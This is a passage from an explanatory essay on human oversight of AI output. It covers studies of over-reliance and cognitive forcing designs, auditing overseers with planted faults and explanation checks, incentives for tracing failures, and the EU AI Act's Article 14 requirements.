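| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people without AI. The designs made no significant difference to overall accuracy. All three had similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than simply waiting.

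People found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which makes it hard to get people to adopt such designs. The benefits were also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding thinking, the share who got the whole replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% with forcing. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be chance. However, both groups became much better at choosing which ingredient to remove.

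Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. A method that helps with meal pictures may therefore fail where a mistake could do serious harm.

The choice of question in a forcing design also matters. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. One group had to look for the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental effort, while combining the two questions may have been useless or even harmful. Yet people rated the question about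 changing a step as more helpful, so an organisation that relied on user ratings would have chosen the weaker design.

Making the AI's answer easier to check may work better than slowing people down. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an AI's explanation. *AI Watchdog* reports that in five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This result fits the decision rule described earlier. Showing overseers evidence without a verdict leaves the judgement to them, and this approach helped Jain and colleagues' raters at first.

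If overseers judged every item before seeing the checker's result, they would lose much of the time the checker saves. An organisation could instead require this for a random tenth of the work, and so regularly measure how well its overseers do unaided. If most of the work is sound, that sample would contain few faults, so the organisation might need to plant some.

### Explaining the fault

An overseer can find a planted fault without knowing why it happened. An organisation can also ask them to explain the cause, make a prediction and name another place where the same fault might appear. The gym's scheduling function, which wrongly merged back-to-back classes, illustrates the difference between a useful answer and one that only fills in the form.

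| Question | An answer that someone can check | An answer that only fills the box |
|---|---|---|
| Why did it happen? | The code counts a class ending at 10 as overlapping one that starts at 10 | "Edge case in the merging logic" |
| What should happen after the repair? | Classes from 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 stay separate, but 9 to 10:30 and 10 to 11 still merge | "The tests will pass" |
| Where else might it appear? | The page that warns about double bookings uses the same comparison | "Nowhere" |

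An auditor can try the predicted examples in a minute and then look at the double-booking page. "Nowhere" may sometimes be correct, but the overseer should be able to say where they looked. If an overseer invents a fifth of their explanations, a random audit of ten has about an 89% chance of including at least one invented explanation. The auditor also has to test the answers, because a well-written explanation can still be empty.

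Asking the maintainer to predict the effect of his change might have kept Debian's keys secure, because he had already admitted that he couldn't. A rule against making a change without such a prediction would have caught the problem without anyone having to suspect him of carelessness.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is requiring each submission to its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but submissions are public and carry their names, so a poor explanation could damage an author's reputation.

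For its 2026 meeting, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini model, partly to help them find technical mistakes before submitting. An author could use such a tool to correct a proof without understanding either the mistake or the correction. A video might reveal this, but the author could also rehearse a script written by an AI system. Viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask what would happen if one of the assumptions were false.

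Overseers can turn explanations into a formality in the same way. A coding agent can supply the cause, the prediction and the other place, and the overseer can paste them into the form. The answers may all be correct, which helps whoever repairs the program, but they don't show that the overseer understands it. An auditor could instead ask a few overseers to explain a recent decision in conversation, without AI, and then change the example. Someone who understands the fault in the gym's program should be able to say what would happen to a class that starts and ends at the same minute.

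These conversations take up two people's time, so they make sense only for a sample of decisions or for unusually risky ones. People who speak well also have an advantage in them. A good overseer may be nervous or not fluent in the auditor's language, so the auditor should score the overseer's prediction, not how well they speak.

### Sending later failures back to the decision

An organisation can also make overseers share the consequences of faults in work they accepted. It needs to record who released the work, what the checker reported and why the overseer accepted the work. When a failure appears months later, somebody can trace it to that decision and ask the same overseer to help repair it.

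In the earlier example, an overseer who bears a tenth of the loss finds a flag worth investigating only if it has more than a 48% chance of being real. Raising the overseer's share to a half would lower that threshold to about 10%. Overseers would also hear about more of the faults they let through.

Too much blame can make overseers check defensively. Suppose a company punishes missed faults so severely that overseers weigh each one three times as heavily as the company does. They will spend an extra 29 minutes investigating a flag with a 2% chance of being real, to save an expected 12 minutes. A doctor in this position might order a needless test or withhold a useful drug. A software reviewer might refuse to approve anything unusual, and people who notice their own mistakes might keep quiet about them.

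Luck also makes the record unreliable. If a careless overseer and a careful one each clear 100 flags without repairs, the careless one might miss 15 real faults and the careful one 5. If each fault has a one in ten chance of being discovered, the careless overseer has about a 21% chance of a clean record, and the careful one has about a 41% chance of at least one discovered failure. A manager who looked only at discovered failures could punish the wrong person.

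It is fairer to judge the decision by what the overseer could have known and how they investigated. The organisation should also count delays and wrongly rejected work, so that rejecting everything doesn't look safe. The case for tracing failures rests mainly on this reasoning about incentives, and a company could test it by introducing the practice in a randomly chosen half of its teams.

### What European law will require

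*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This doesn't apply to police, border, migration and asylum work where the law considers it disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because if each person misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both. If the second person just accepts the first one's verdict, the figure stays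 at 20%.

These requirements do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote identification. They start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. But suppliers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

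Knowing about the risk of AI error may help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples for a made-up medical diagnosis with help from a biased AI. Warnings made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security incidents approved more actions without close review, so knowing about a danger doesn't reliably make people careful.

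Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers catch mistakes. A supplier might try to meet the awareness requirement with an on-screen warning, or build in planted errors so that an employer can see how often its staff accept a wrong answer.
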